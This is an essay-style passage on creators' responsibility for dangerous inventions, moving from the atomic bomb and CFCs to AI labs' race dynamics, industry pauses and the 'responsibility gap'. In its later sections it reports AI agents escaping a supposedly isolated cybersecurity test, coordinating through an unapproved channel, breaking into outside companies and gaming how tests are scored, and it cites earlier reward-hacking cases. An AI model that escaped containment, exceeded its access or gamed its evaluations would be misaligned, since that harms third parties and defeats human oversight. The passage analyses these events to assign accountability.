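Whether a creator has this justification depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose his project would carry a risk *r* of catastrophe. If he refuses, someone else will build the thing with probability *q*, and their version will carry a risk *r′*. The total risk is then *r* if he builds and *q* × *r′* if he refuses, so refusing lowers it only when

*r* > *q* · *r′*.

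Suppose a technology carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe whoever builds it, and there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else will build it if its creator refuses. Refusing then lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that means 8 million fewer expected deaths, about the population of New York City, so the creator still has a very strong reason to refuse.

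If the replacement is careless and would create a risk of 2 per cent, refusing leaves a risk of 1.8 per cent. Building then looks safer by 0.8 percentage points, or 64 million expected deaths. George is in this position, and his replacement is certain to appear. When the replacement is twice as dangerous as the creator, building looks safer if the chance of being replaced is above one half.

Creators tend to choose these numbers themselves. They know their own precautions in detail and their rivals' mostly by rumour, and they usually want to go ahead. The formula also leaves out three things, and these omissions generally favour building.

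It assumes that the creator takes the replacement's place. George does, because there is only one post. In most industries a rival can build the thing as well. Let *p* be the chance that a rival builds one even though the creator has done so, and let *s* be the risk of the rival's version once the two are competing. Ignoring the small chance that both go wrong, building is safer only when

*r* + *p* · *s* < *q* · *r′*.

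With the careless rival above, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent. If *s* is 2 per cent, building is safer only if the chance that the rival also builds is below 40 per cent. If competition makes the rival skip tests and *s* rises to 3 per cent, that chance has to be below about 27 per cent. If *s* is 3 per cent and the rival is certain to build too, a creator who joined in to make things safer has raised the risk from 1.8 to about 4 per cent.

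A creator's success can also help others build the same technology. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, because spies had passed on the design. Soviet physicists would have built a bomb eventually, but in 1949 they were following the Americans, so the Americans can hardly cite them as proof that the bomb was coming anyway.

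The third omission is time, because someone else might have built the technology later. If nobody had been able to build an atomic bomb before 1950, the Second World War would have ended without one. The outcome would have been different, though not necessarily better, since the first use could then have come in a war between two countries that both had bombs. Sometimes nobody else ever builds it. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being.

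### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939, realised that year that uranium might make a bomb. The Independent quotes his later account, in which he feared that someone would build one but "the thought that I would do it did not occur." He changed his mind because he thought Germany might build one and, like Frisch and Peierls, believed the only protection would be an Allied bomb. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, reproduces the passage from Rotblat's 1985 essay, where Rotblat adds that he never imagined the Allies using their bomb, even on Germany.

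In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 where General Leslie Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once the German effort had failed.

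Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, so he asked them why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide. None of them gave the excuse that someone else would finish the job, although it would have been true.

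Judged by the formula, Rotblat's departure achieved nothing, because the project still tested a bomb less than seven months later. His departure also didn't have the side effects that Glover hoped for, because hardly anyone knew why Rotblat had left. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that most of it was made up, but the chief still insisted that he keep his reasons for leaving to himself. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

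Yet unlike most of his colleagues, he kept checking whether the rival that had prompted him to join was still competing, and he stopped work when it wasn't. A creator who builds something only because an enemy would otherwise build it first loses that justification once the enemy gives up. The colleagues who stayed to shorten the war with Japan had a different, serious justification, but those who stayed because they were curious did not.

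Leaving did not undo the work Rotblat had already done, and he never claimed it had. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Forty years after leaving, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### Scientists who kept their results back

A scientist can also refuse by not publishing. In the seventeenth century Robert Boyle concealed what he had learned about poisons and explosives, even from his closest friends. After Hiroshima the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to send an old paper to a researcher at an aircraft company. He admitted that the man could get it with enough effort, and that his refusal was a formal protest. But unlike Rotblat he had an audience, because he sent his reply to the *Atlantic Monthly*, which printed it.

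Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Early in 1939 he also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris not to publish their measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. They published anyway, and by the end of April German physicists had written to their government about uranium.

The following year Szilard had more success. Enrico Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that contained impurities and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the project, because it was also short of money and official interest. But Bothe,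 a first-rate physicist and the obvious person to replace Fermi on this measurement, got it wrong.

Secrecy probably works more often than it seems to, because we hear about the secrets that came out but can't tell a successfully hidden discovery from one that nobody made.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He was very likely right, since several people had independently worked out versions of backpropagation, the training method that he and two colleagues made popular in 1986. But this shows only that his refusal would not have prevented much. He gave a better defence in the same interview, that he had thought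 machines cleverer than people were at least thirty to fifty years away. Anyone who joins the field now has heard his warning and can't use that defence.

### Many hands and small shares

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Blaming only the person at the top ignores what the subordinates knew and did, and blaming everyone equally holds the typist as responsible as the minister. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually by what they contributed and what they knew at the time.

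Glover argues that when small harms add up, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if nobody could notice that person's contribution. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. On Glover's view, each bandit is still responsible for taking the equivalent of one lunch.

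This fits CFCs well. In 1974, a manufacturer with 1 per cent of the market could truthfully say that closing its plant would not save the ozone layer. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on Glover, calls this kind of reasoning a "size illusion". An act can be tiny compared with the whole problem and still matter a great deal to some people, in this case those who would otherwise get skin cancer.

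Dividing responsibility equally among everyone who contributed works badly for the atomic bomb. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and the two bombs killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000. Equal shares would make each worker responsible for roughly one death, whether they ran a canteen or designed the detonators. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit listed this kind of sum among five mistakes in moral mathematics. He imagined a hundred trapped miners who can be lifted out if four people stand on a platform. With equal shares, each of the four gets credit for saving 25 lives. But if one of them could save ten other people elsewhere, and a fifth person is ready to take his place, he should go.

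Parfit agrees that replaceability matters when someone is deciding what to do, but he denies that it is all that matters. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each gunman can say that his own shot made no difference, yet together they killed him. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid including everyone, he limits the set to the acts of the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

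At Los Alamos, the group whose work made a difference was not very large. The project could have replaced its canteen staff within a week, and Rotblat's departure hardly affected it. But if a few dozen of the senior physicists had left with him, they might well have delayed the bomb past the end of the war. Even if each of them could say that he made no difference, they could not say that of the group as a whole.

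Another mistake Parfit describes is ignoring very small chances. In his example, the engineers of a nuclear reactor disregard any component fault with a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a disaster, because each chance seems too small to matter. If each reactor has a thousand such components and there are a hundred reactors, there are 100,000 such chances of disaster every day, and the first disaster will come after about ten days on average.

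Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, bases accountability on what people intend rather than on how much difference they make. In *Complicity* (2000) he discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of aircraft took part, and the fire would have been about as bad without any one of them. Kutz holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a joint project is accountable for what the group does, however little their own part adds. The physicists had joined a plan to build an atomic bomb, but the young women who ran the uranium-enrichment machines at Oak Ridge had not, because they didn't know what they were making. Kutz's principle identifies who is accountable but not how much blame each person deserves, which still depends on rank, knowledge and how hard it would have been to leave. The principle also doesn't cover rival companies, because they share no project. If together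 they cause a disaster that none of them intended, Parfit's account of sets of acts that together cause harm describes them better.

### Whether a firm can be to blame

When people can't find a guilty individual, they sometimes blame the firm. Porter and colleagues think a firm's agency consists of its members' agency, so the firm could be to blame only if some of them were. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can reach a view that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors agree to release a product only if the tests were thorough and the safeguards work, and to settle each question by majority vote.

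| | Tests were thorough | Safeguards work | Would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company releases the product because each question got two votes out of three, even though two of the three directors think releasing it is wrong. If the product then kills people, each of those two can say that he voted honestly and opposed the release.

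They are still partly to blame, since they could see where the votes were leading and could have asked to reconsider. Individuals are to blame more often than this puzzle suggests. But in a large firm the procedures may be decades old and the people who wrote them dead. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, engineers gave a piece of flight-control software much more power over the tail, and some of the people who had assessed the earlier version never learned of the change. Two crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors brought to trial. The jury could be right and Boeing still be to blame, because a company that lets safety information get lost is at fault for how it runs itself.

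Blaming the firm does not excuse an engineer who knew about a fault and kept quiet, just as blaming a gangster does not excuse the killer he hired.

### "Safer in our hands"

AI companies usually offer a version of the replacement excuse in which somebody is going to build powerful AI, so it had better be somebody careful like them. Dario Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he and his co-founders left their previous employer because they did not feel its leaders took such concerns seriously. He called the four years since then almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of doing things. He cited Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, which means looking inside AI models to find out why they do what they do, as evidence of its commitment.

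Unlike George, the founders of Anthropic displaced nobody. OpenAI did not close when Anthropic opened, so the new company was an additional competitor. Suppose the existing companies together carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and the newcomer added another 1 per cent. To break even, it would have had to cut the others' risk by a tenth. That is possible, because rivals can copy its safety research, as well as any policy that embarrasses them. But the side-by-side experiment can't show whether Anthropic reduced the total risk, because it compares Anthropic with OpenAI rather than with a world without Anthropic.

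In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain a well-known reason to expect the opposite effect. Testing a system properly takes time and money, while the first company to release one may win customers, data and staff. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less on safety than it would like, even if they would all prefer that everyone spent more. Askell et al. concede that the advantage of being first may turn out to be weak, in which case much of this pressure would disappear.

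They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Saying that someone else will build it can be too. If five companies each say this, each may be right about the other four, but if all five stopped, none of them would be building it. The excuse works for each company individually but not for the five as a group, and the same was true of the physicists at Los Alamos.

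### Slowing down together

A company that cites its rivals as a reason to continue therefore has a duty to find out whether they would stop too. Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another, they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose little if somebody cheats, the cheat gains little, and they all lose badly if nobody cooperates. AI developers who believe their own estimates of the danger plainly meet the last condition. Trust is harder to establish. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly enlarged its own programme.

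Employees argued for coordination in a letter in July 2026. On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed stationing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of the whole industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, which it could do alone. According to *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, an article in UA.News' Chinese edition, Sam Altman replied almost at once that he agreed about slowing down, and Elon Musk also expressed support.

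Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said that the pause had made it lose ground to its competitors. So OpenAI still had a choice despite the competitive pressure.

Anthropic followed on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident had prompted the delay, but the company wanted better security and alignment before it went further.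 Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Those figures limit the replacement excuse, although Amodei did not say so. A company that is three months ahead can wait six weeks and still be first. While its lead lasts, it can't justify its speed by saying that a rival would have overtaken it, so it needs another reason. The leading American companies could make the same calculation together about their lead over China.

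The delay is modest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, though Amodei says he will extend the pause if he is not satisfied with security by January. Anthropic is also moving more than a hundred additional employees to safety and security work. Business Standard describes another of the company's experiments, a small but direct check on AI systems improving their successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable.

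None of this binds anyone else. UA.News reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, does not think the industry needs to slow down. It also reports that an agreement between competitors to slow down could be illegal collusion, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Amodei has concluded that only legislation can make every company comply. Critics reply that the market leaders want rules that will keep newcomers out, and that slowing down would save the leaders a great deal of money. Both claims may be true, and such motives are a reason to examine the proposed rules closely, but they don't show that a slower race would be more dangerous.

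A company that carries on while others pause also makes them lose more by pausing. Glover discusses a group of men pushing a car uphill, where anyone who stops pushing leaves the rest with a heavier load. He thought this was unfair in a way that not voting isn't, because one person's failure to vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. A developer who keeps training while everyone else pauses is like the man who stops pushing, and his rivals' caution doesn't excuse him.

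Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes a statement OpenAI made on the same day as Amodei's second essay, declaring that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control over the future. OpenAI also asked for common standards, so that careful companies would not lose out to hasty ones. The request is reasonable, but the declaration makes no exception for what rivals might do. If OpenAI means it, there is a point at which it would refuse to build even though someone else might go ahead, so it can no longer fully justify building by pointing to its competitors.

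## Inventions that act on their own

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of several hundred AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents were far from superintelligent. The company was testing how well they could break into computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test.

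Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. A creator who blames the users can at least name a person who chose the harm. Here nobody chose it, and under premise 1 of the case against responsibility, the creator's responsibility ends in this case too.

### The break-ins of 2026

For a test of its models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, reports that the agents' campaign lasted four and a half days and included about 17,600 recovered actions. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to DT Next's *Loss of control*, Hugging Face suspected something unusual and contacted the FBI. It made the attack public on 16 July. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI dates its own discovery of the attack to 20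 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. That day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had assumed they wanted to cheat by stealing the answers.

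Other developers' models also broke into outside systems. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic had checked its own systems and disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They happened during badly configured tests going back to April. Google admitted that its Gemini system had broken into three companies, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, adds that AI models meddled with government websites, and that their creators knew nothing about any of these attacks at the time. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, but a catastrophe that began the same way would also raise the question of whether the makers were responsible.

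Commentators disagree about how much control the developers had. A column in the Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), argues that the systems never left their handlers' control, and that the handlers encouraged them and then stopped paying attention. The first claim can't be right, because nobody controls agents whose activities they know nothing about. An editorial in The Korea Times, *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), is more careful, reporting that later analyses traced the incidents less to mysterious new abilities than to flaws in oversight and engineering that known precautions, such as continuous monitoring, can reduce. On that view, the developers lost control but could have kept it.

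### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument for excusing the makers is older than any of these systems. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines would do harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. He discusses moral and legal responsibility together. Applied to blame, his argument runs as follows.

1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
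2. Control requires that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
3. A learning machine forms its own rules from experience, so its makers can neither predict what it will do in a particular situation nor prevent all its mistakes.
4. Its operators often can't either, because the machine works too fast, knows more than they do, or runs where no expert is available.
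5. Therefore a learning machine can do harm for which it is fair to blame nobody.

Matthias supports premise 1 with the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Her signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames her, and society absorbs the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and has learned from video which kinds of ground are easy to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the machine acted on experience it gathered after landing.

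Premise 3 rests on a change in how people make software. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct every error. Someone who trains a neural network adjusts a mass of numbers until the outputs are right, but can't tell from those numbers what the network has learned. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, mistakes are part of the method. Matthias was mostly thinking of machines that keep learning while in use. The numbers inside today's language models usually stay fixed after training, but the models are just as hard to interpret. He also expected agents to act out of their creators' sight, so a creator might learn of a fault only much later. OpenAI was in that position for a week after the attack on Hugging Face.

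Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because Matthias counts supervision as impossible even when it is ruled out only "for economic reasons". A company that could watch its machines but finds it too expensive is choosing to save the money.

Matthias thought it was unrealistic to give up learning machines, because traffic control and medical diagnosis were already too complex for simpler programs. If he was right about that and about the other premises, people will have to get used to harms that nobody is to blame for.

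### The decision to train and release

Premise 3 is about what a machine does at a particular moment. Its makers had full control over other decisions they made earlier. The technician on Earth isn't to blame for failing to see a hole during a sandstorm, but if she had sent the machine out in the storm when she could have waited a day, the loss would be her fault.

Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote. In one of his examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if it failed to advertise their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It is central to the responsibility of creators, because direct responsibility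 rests on the act of building, and manufacturers build and sell lifts deliberately.

OpenAI likewise chose to run the test, switch off the filters, and rely on isolating the agents, and it chose how closely to watch them. Sunday Examiner's *Call for greater human accountability essential after recent AI security breaches* (2026) quotes a critic, Sanders, who calls switching off the safeguards "a defensible research decision". He is right, because a developer can't find out the worst a system could do while a filter is stopping it. But removing one safeguard makes the others more important, just as a laboratory that has good reasons to work with a live virus instead of a weakened one needs better door seals.

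OpenAI's pause in September shows that although it couldn't predict each thing its agents would do, it could decide whether they ran at all.

Sanders adds that "somebody is always answerable". Anyone who sets an agent running is answerable in Duff's sense of having to give an explanation. Whether that explanation clears them depends on what they could have expected.

### Predicting the kind of failure

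Matthias rejects the reply that makers can predict a machine's mistakes statistically. He writes that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against error. That is true, but a person can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing when or where the harm will occur. For example, a bar owner who serves a driver eight whiskies can be to blame for the crash that follows, even though he couldn't have predicted where it would happen.

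Hilbert illustrates this with a manufacturer who sells a fair die that injures somebody whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. The manufacturer can't predict which roll will cause an injury, but he chose the die, and he can work out that any five rolls carry a risk of one in 1,296. (Hilbert gives 0.01 per cent, which is roughly the chance for one particular number.) A language model is like a die with a huge number of sides. Its developer chooses the process that makes some answers likely and others rare, but doesn't choose any particular answer.

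One of Matthias's own examples supports this reply. He describes a program that checks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers could not predict which patients it would misdiagnose. But they knew that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, so they built the program to raise false alarms more often than it missed cancers. People who can decide which mistakes a machine will tend to make have a good deal of control over it.

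This reply works only if the kind of failure is described narrowly enough to suggest a precaution. If "something may go wrong" counts as a kind of failure, developers can foresee every failure. "An agent that is trying to get a high score may take a route nobody authorised" is narrow enough, because a developer who expects this can block unauthorised routes and watch for agents taking them.

OpenAI had known about that kind of failure for years. Its *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) described a program that was supposed to win a boat race. The program scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. In September 2024, the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, the company's safety report on one of its models, described a case much closer to the events of July 2026. A cybersecurity exercise had failed to start properly,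 and the model got the answer anyway by gaining access to part of the system running the test.

OpenAI could not have known that its agents would attack Hugging Face, and it seems to have been new for hundreds of agents to cooperate through a channel of their own. But OpenAI knew that a model in a cybersecurity test might go outside the test, and it had just removed the filters that would have made this less dangerous. On the published facts, it was negligent to monitor the agents so loosely that Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. Anthropic had less warning in April, but it didn't need much to check that a test was configured properly. Any developer whose agents broke into someone else's systems in September had more warning, because it had read about the July attack.

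### Accepting responsibility in advance

Some philosophers would close the gap by having someone voluntarily accept responsibility. Matthias says that an operator who runs a machine as its manual specifies signals that she accepts responsibility for it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens extended this idea to military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), proposing that a person of high enough rank could agree beforehand to answer for whatever a robot did, including things nobody could predict. Ministers do something similar when they resign over mistakes by officials they have never met.

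Such an agreement is useful. If a senior manager at OpenAI had personally agreed to answer for the July test, she would have had a strong reason to ask who was watching the agents. But signing a document can't make a person blameworthy. If a receptionist had signed instead, she would have been no more guilty of the break-in than the tenant's brother, who signed the lease as guarantor, was of the burst hose. Her signature could give her a duty to prevent harm or to pay for it, and she would be to blame only if she neglected that duty. She would need the power to stop the test to have a real chance of preventing harm.

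The proposal to let a volunteer take responsibility works worst for the largest harms. A minister can resign and a company can pay compensation, but no one can make amends for a catastrophe that kills everyone. The people at risk also have not agreed to let a volunteer take responsibility for it.

### Gaps that do no harm

The last reply is that there are gaps but they need not matter. For example, nobody was to blame for the vehicle on Mars, and nobody needed to be. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that a gap can be welcome. Some choices, such as which of two dying patients gets the last bed in intensive care, leave a person with a moral burden whatever she decides. Letting a machine choose would spare her that burden.

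A gap in responsibility does little damage if the makers took reasonable care and somebody looks after the victims, but it does a lot if developers can create one whenever it suits them. A company that could escape blame by making its machines less predictable would have a reason to do so, and people have most reason to fear the least predictable machines. So an unpredictable result should excuse a developer only if the developer took reasonable steps to predict and contain it.

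Some cases will pass that test. An agent that its makers have tested thoroughly and monitor closely may still do harm of a kind no expert had thought of. The makers would then be no more to blame than Thomas Midgley was for the ozone hole his refrigerants helped cause. This gap in responsibility is real, but it existed before learning machines. Matthias's argument shows that learning machines will make such cases more common, but not that every harm they do is one of them.

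### Hilbert's five layers

If makers are responsible for what their machines do, several of them may have to share that responsibility. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes a way to sort them in his paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 30 October 2026. He divides the life of an AI system into five layers, numbered from zero, each made up of decisions by identifiable people. The right-hand column below applies the layers to the July test.

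| Layer | Who usually decides | The July test |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The objective the system learns to pursue | Investors and developer | OpenAI |
| 1. Training: data, design and corrections | Developer | OpenAI |
| 2. Deployment: setting, audience and safeguards | The company offering the service | OpenAI, which switched off the filters |
| 3. Instructions | User | OpenAI, which set the test |
| 4. Watching for harm and correcting it | Users and operators | OpenAI, which found out on 20 July |

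Hilbert asks three questions at each layer. Was the decision this party's own, and how specifically did they intend what followed? Did the decision help cause a harm they could foresee, and would a reasonable alternative have reduced the risk? What share of the responsibility is theirs? He writes that it "takes a village to raise an AI", but in July OpenAI filled every role. The case is therefore simpler than most because OpenAI can't blame a careless customer, though it is still hard to divide responsibility among the many people inside the company.

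The layers are more useful when different companies are involved. In one of Hilbert's examples, a chat service does not connect a message about a school shooting with the same user's later searches for a map of a particular school and for nearby gun shops. The service's designers had cut the model's memory between messages and added no safeguards, so responsibility shifts towards them and away from the developer of the underlying model. Responsibility also shifts towards a customer who removes the developer's safeguards. Hilbert admits that such cases can be hard to prove, and the remedies he suggests are mostly legal.

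He also claims that the chain of human intention behind an AI system never breaks, because a human always set the objective it learned from. If one AI system trains another, the chain only gets longer. But an unbroken chain of human choices also connects Michael Faraday's experiments with electricity to the electric chair. The objective is also often a poor guide to blame. Language models begin by learning to predict the next word in a text, and a person who chooses that objective doesn't thereby intend the model to break into companies. Responsibility depends mostly on Hilbert's second question, which is the familiar one about foresight and precautions.

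He also goes too far when he says that unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal "deepens" the responsibility of whoever set the goal. It does so only if they should have expected that sort of behaviour. If surprise alone deepened responsibility, a developer would be more to blame the more surprised it was.

He concedes too much when he says the chain would break if a machine could replace all its objectives with ones that did not come from any human, which he says no existing system can do. Somebody would still have had to build that machine. If they knew what it could do, they could answer for choosing to make something that would pursue aims nobody had set.

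### Parents, owners and employers

People were responsible for beings they could not fully control long before computers existed. Hilbert's main comparison is with parents, and it has been used in this field since 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that the way to make a thinking machine might be to build a child-like one and teach it. A parent can be at fault for an accident she didn't intend, for example if she lets her son cycle to school without finding out whether he needs glasses. This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictability always excuses an invention's creators.

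But AI developers, unlike parents, design a system's basic drives and can test a thousand copies before releasing it. A mistake in training also does more widespread harm than a mistake in raising a child, because it affects every copy of the model. As children grow up, responsibility for their actions mostly passes from their parents to them. Nobody has proposed a good test for when an AI system should become responsible for its own actions, and its developer shouldn't be the one to apply such a test.

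Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, a group at Harvard, based on medieval English law about animals. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held responsible for them. A Pomeranian is a less dangerous system with an owner, such as New York City's chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A pit bull, such as a system that ranks patients in an emergency room, also has an owner but needs stricter rules. A fox is a less dangerous system with no owner, such as a freely copied model that gives bad coding advice. A wolf is dangerous and has no owner, which is why people killed wolves. By this scheme, OpenAI's agents were pit bulls, except for several days when they had no master and were wolves.

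Comparing AI systems to animals explains why owning something dangerous brings extra duties, but the comparison fails because people don't create wild animals. A dangerous AI system without an owner still has a creator, who may have released it knowing that no one could call it back. Treating the system like a wild animal ignores that creator's role. People also have thousands of years of experience with dogs, so owners know roughly what a dog can do, while the developer of a new model has to find out what it can do.

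The comparison with employers best fits what happened in July. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver had blocked a rival's omnibus against his employer's written orders. The court still held the company liable because he was doing its work, even though he did it badly. OpenAI's agents also broke rules while doing the task they had been set. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, note that courts add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. If the same rule covered AI agents, a company could not avoid liability by replacing its staff with software and blaming the software.

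But an employer pays because an employee did wrong, even if the employer is blameless. If an AI system can't do wrong, the rule can't make its developer liable. And because the rule applies to blameless employers, it can't show whether a developer is to blame. Employers also depend on their employees' consciences. Managers are entitled to assume that most clerks would refuse to burgle a competitor to meet a target, but a developer is entitled to assume this about an AI agent only after careful testing.

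Unlike parents, owners and employers, developers design what they take charge of, so comparisons with these groups tend to understate developers' responsibility.

### Whether the machine could be to blame

OpenAI's agents made plans, exchanged messages about them and carried them out. Most of us would blame people who did this. Lima and Cha list five conditions for moral responsibility. The agents plainly met the one about causing the harm and perhaps the one about knowledge, but it is doubtful whether they met the one about moral agency.

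A version of *The Accountability Vacuum* published by AIhub attributes some of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that acts without supervision, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for someone who acts on principles she has thought about and accepted. The article says that citing a system's "autonomous nature" to explain a failure draws attention away from the people who trained it and gave it its permissions, and this is right. It also says that no current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense. That is probably right too, but nobody has a reliable test for it. Many models can explain why breaking into a company is wrong, but it is hard to tell whether they understand the explanation or only reproduce it.

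Robert Sparrow gave a different reason for doubt in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that a machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. But a murderer who dies before his arrest can't be punished either, and he is still to blame. A better test is whether the system can recognise people's interests as reasons not to do something, and hold back because of them.

If some future agent could be blamed for what it does, its maker might argue that the agent's free choice came between his own conduct and the harm. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, this would help him only if the agent acted on a motive that he had not given it. The agents in July were trying to succeed at a test that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI was also supposed to be guarding them. The young offenders in *Dorset Yacht* could certainly be blamed for what they did, but that alone did not clear the Home Office. If anything,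 a developer who knew that its agents could form bad intentions would be more to blame for watching them carelessly.

If a developer brings up an artificial moral agent with great care, and the agent behaves well for years under independent scrutiny but then commits a crime for reasons entirely its own, the developer might bear little or no blame, like the parents of a grown man who turns to murder. No AI company was in that position in 2026. A company that claimed to be would also have to justify renting out a moral agent.

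### How people divide the blame

Many people blame AI systems, whether or not philosophers think they should. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, British and American volunteers read short stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, and rated each party on scales from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 50 participants read about a user who asks the system to make money, and the system chooses hacking by itself. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. The effect size was 0.66, which psychologists conventionally call medium.

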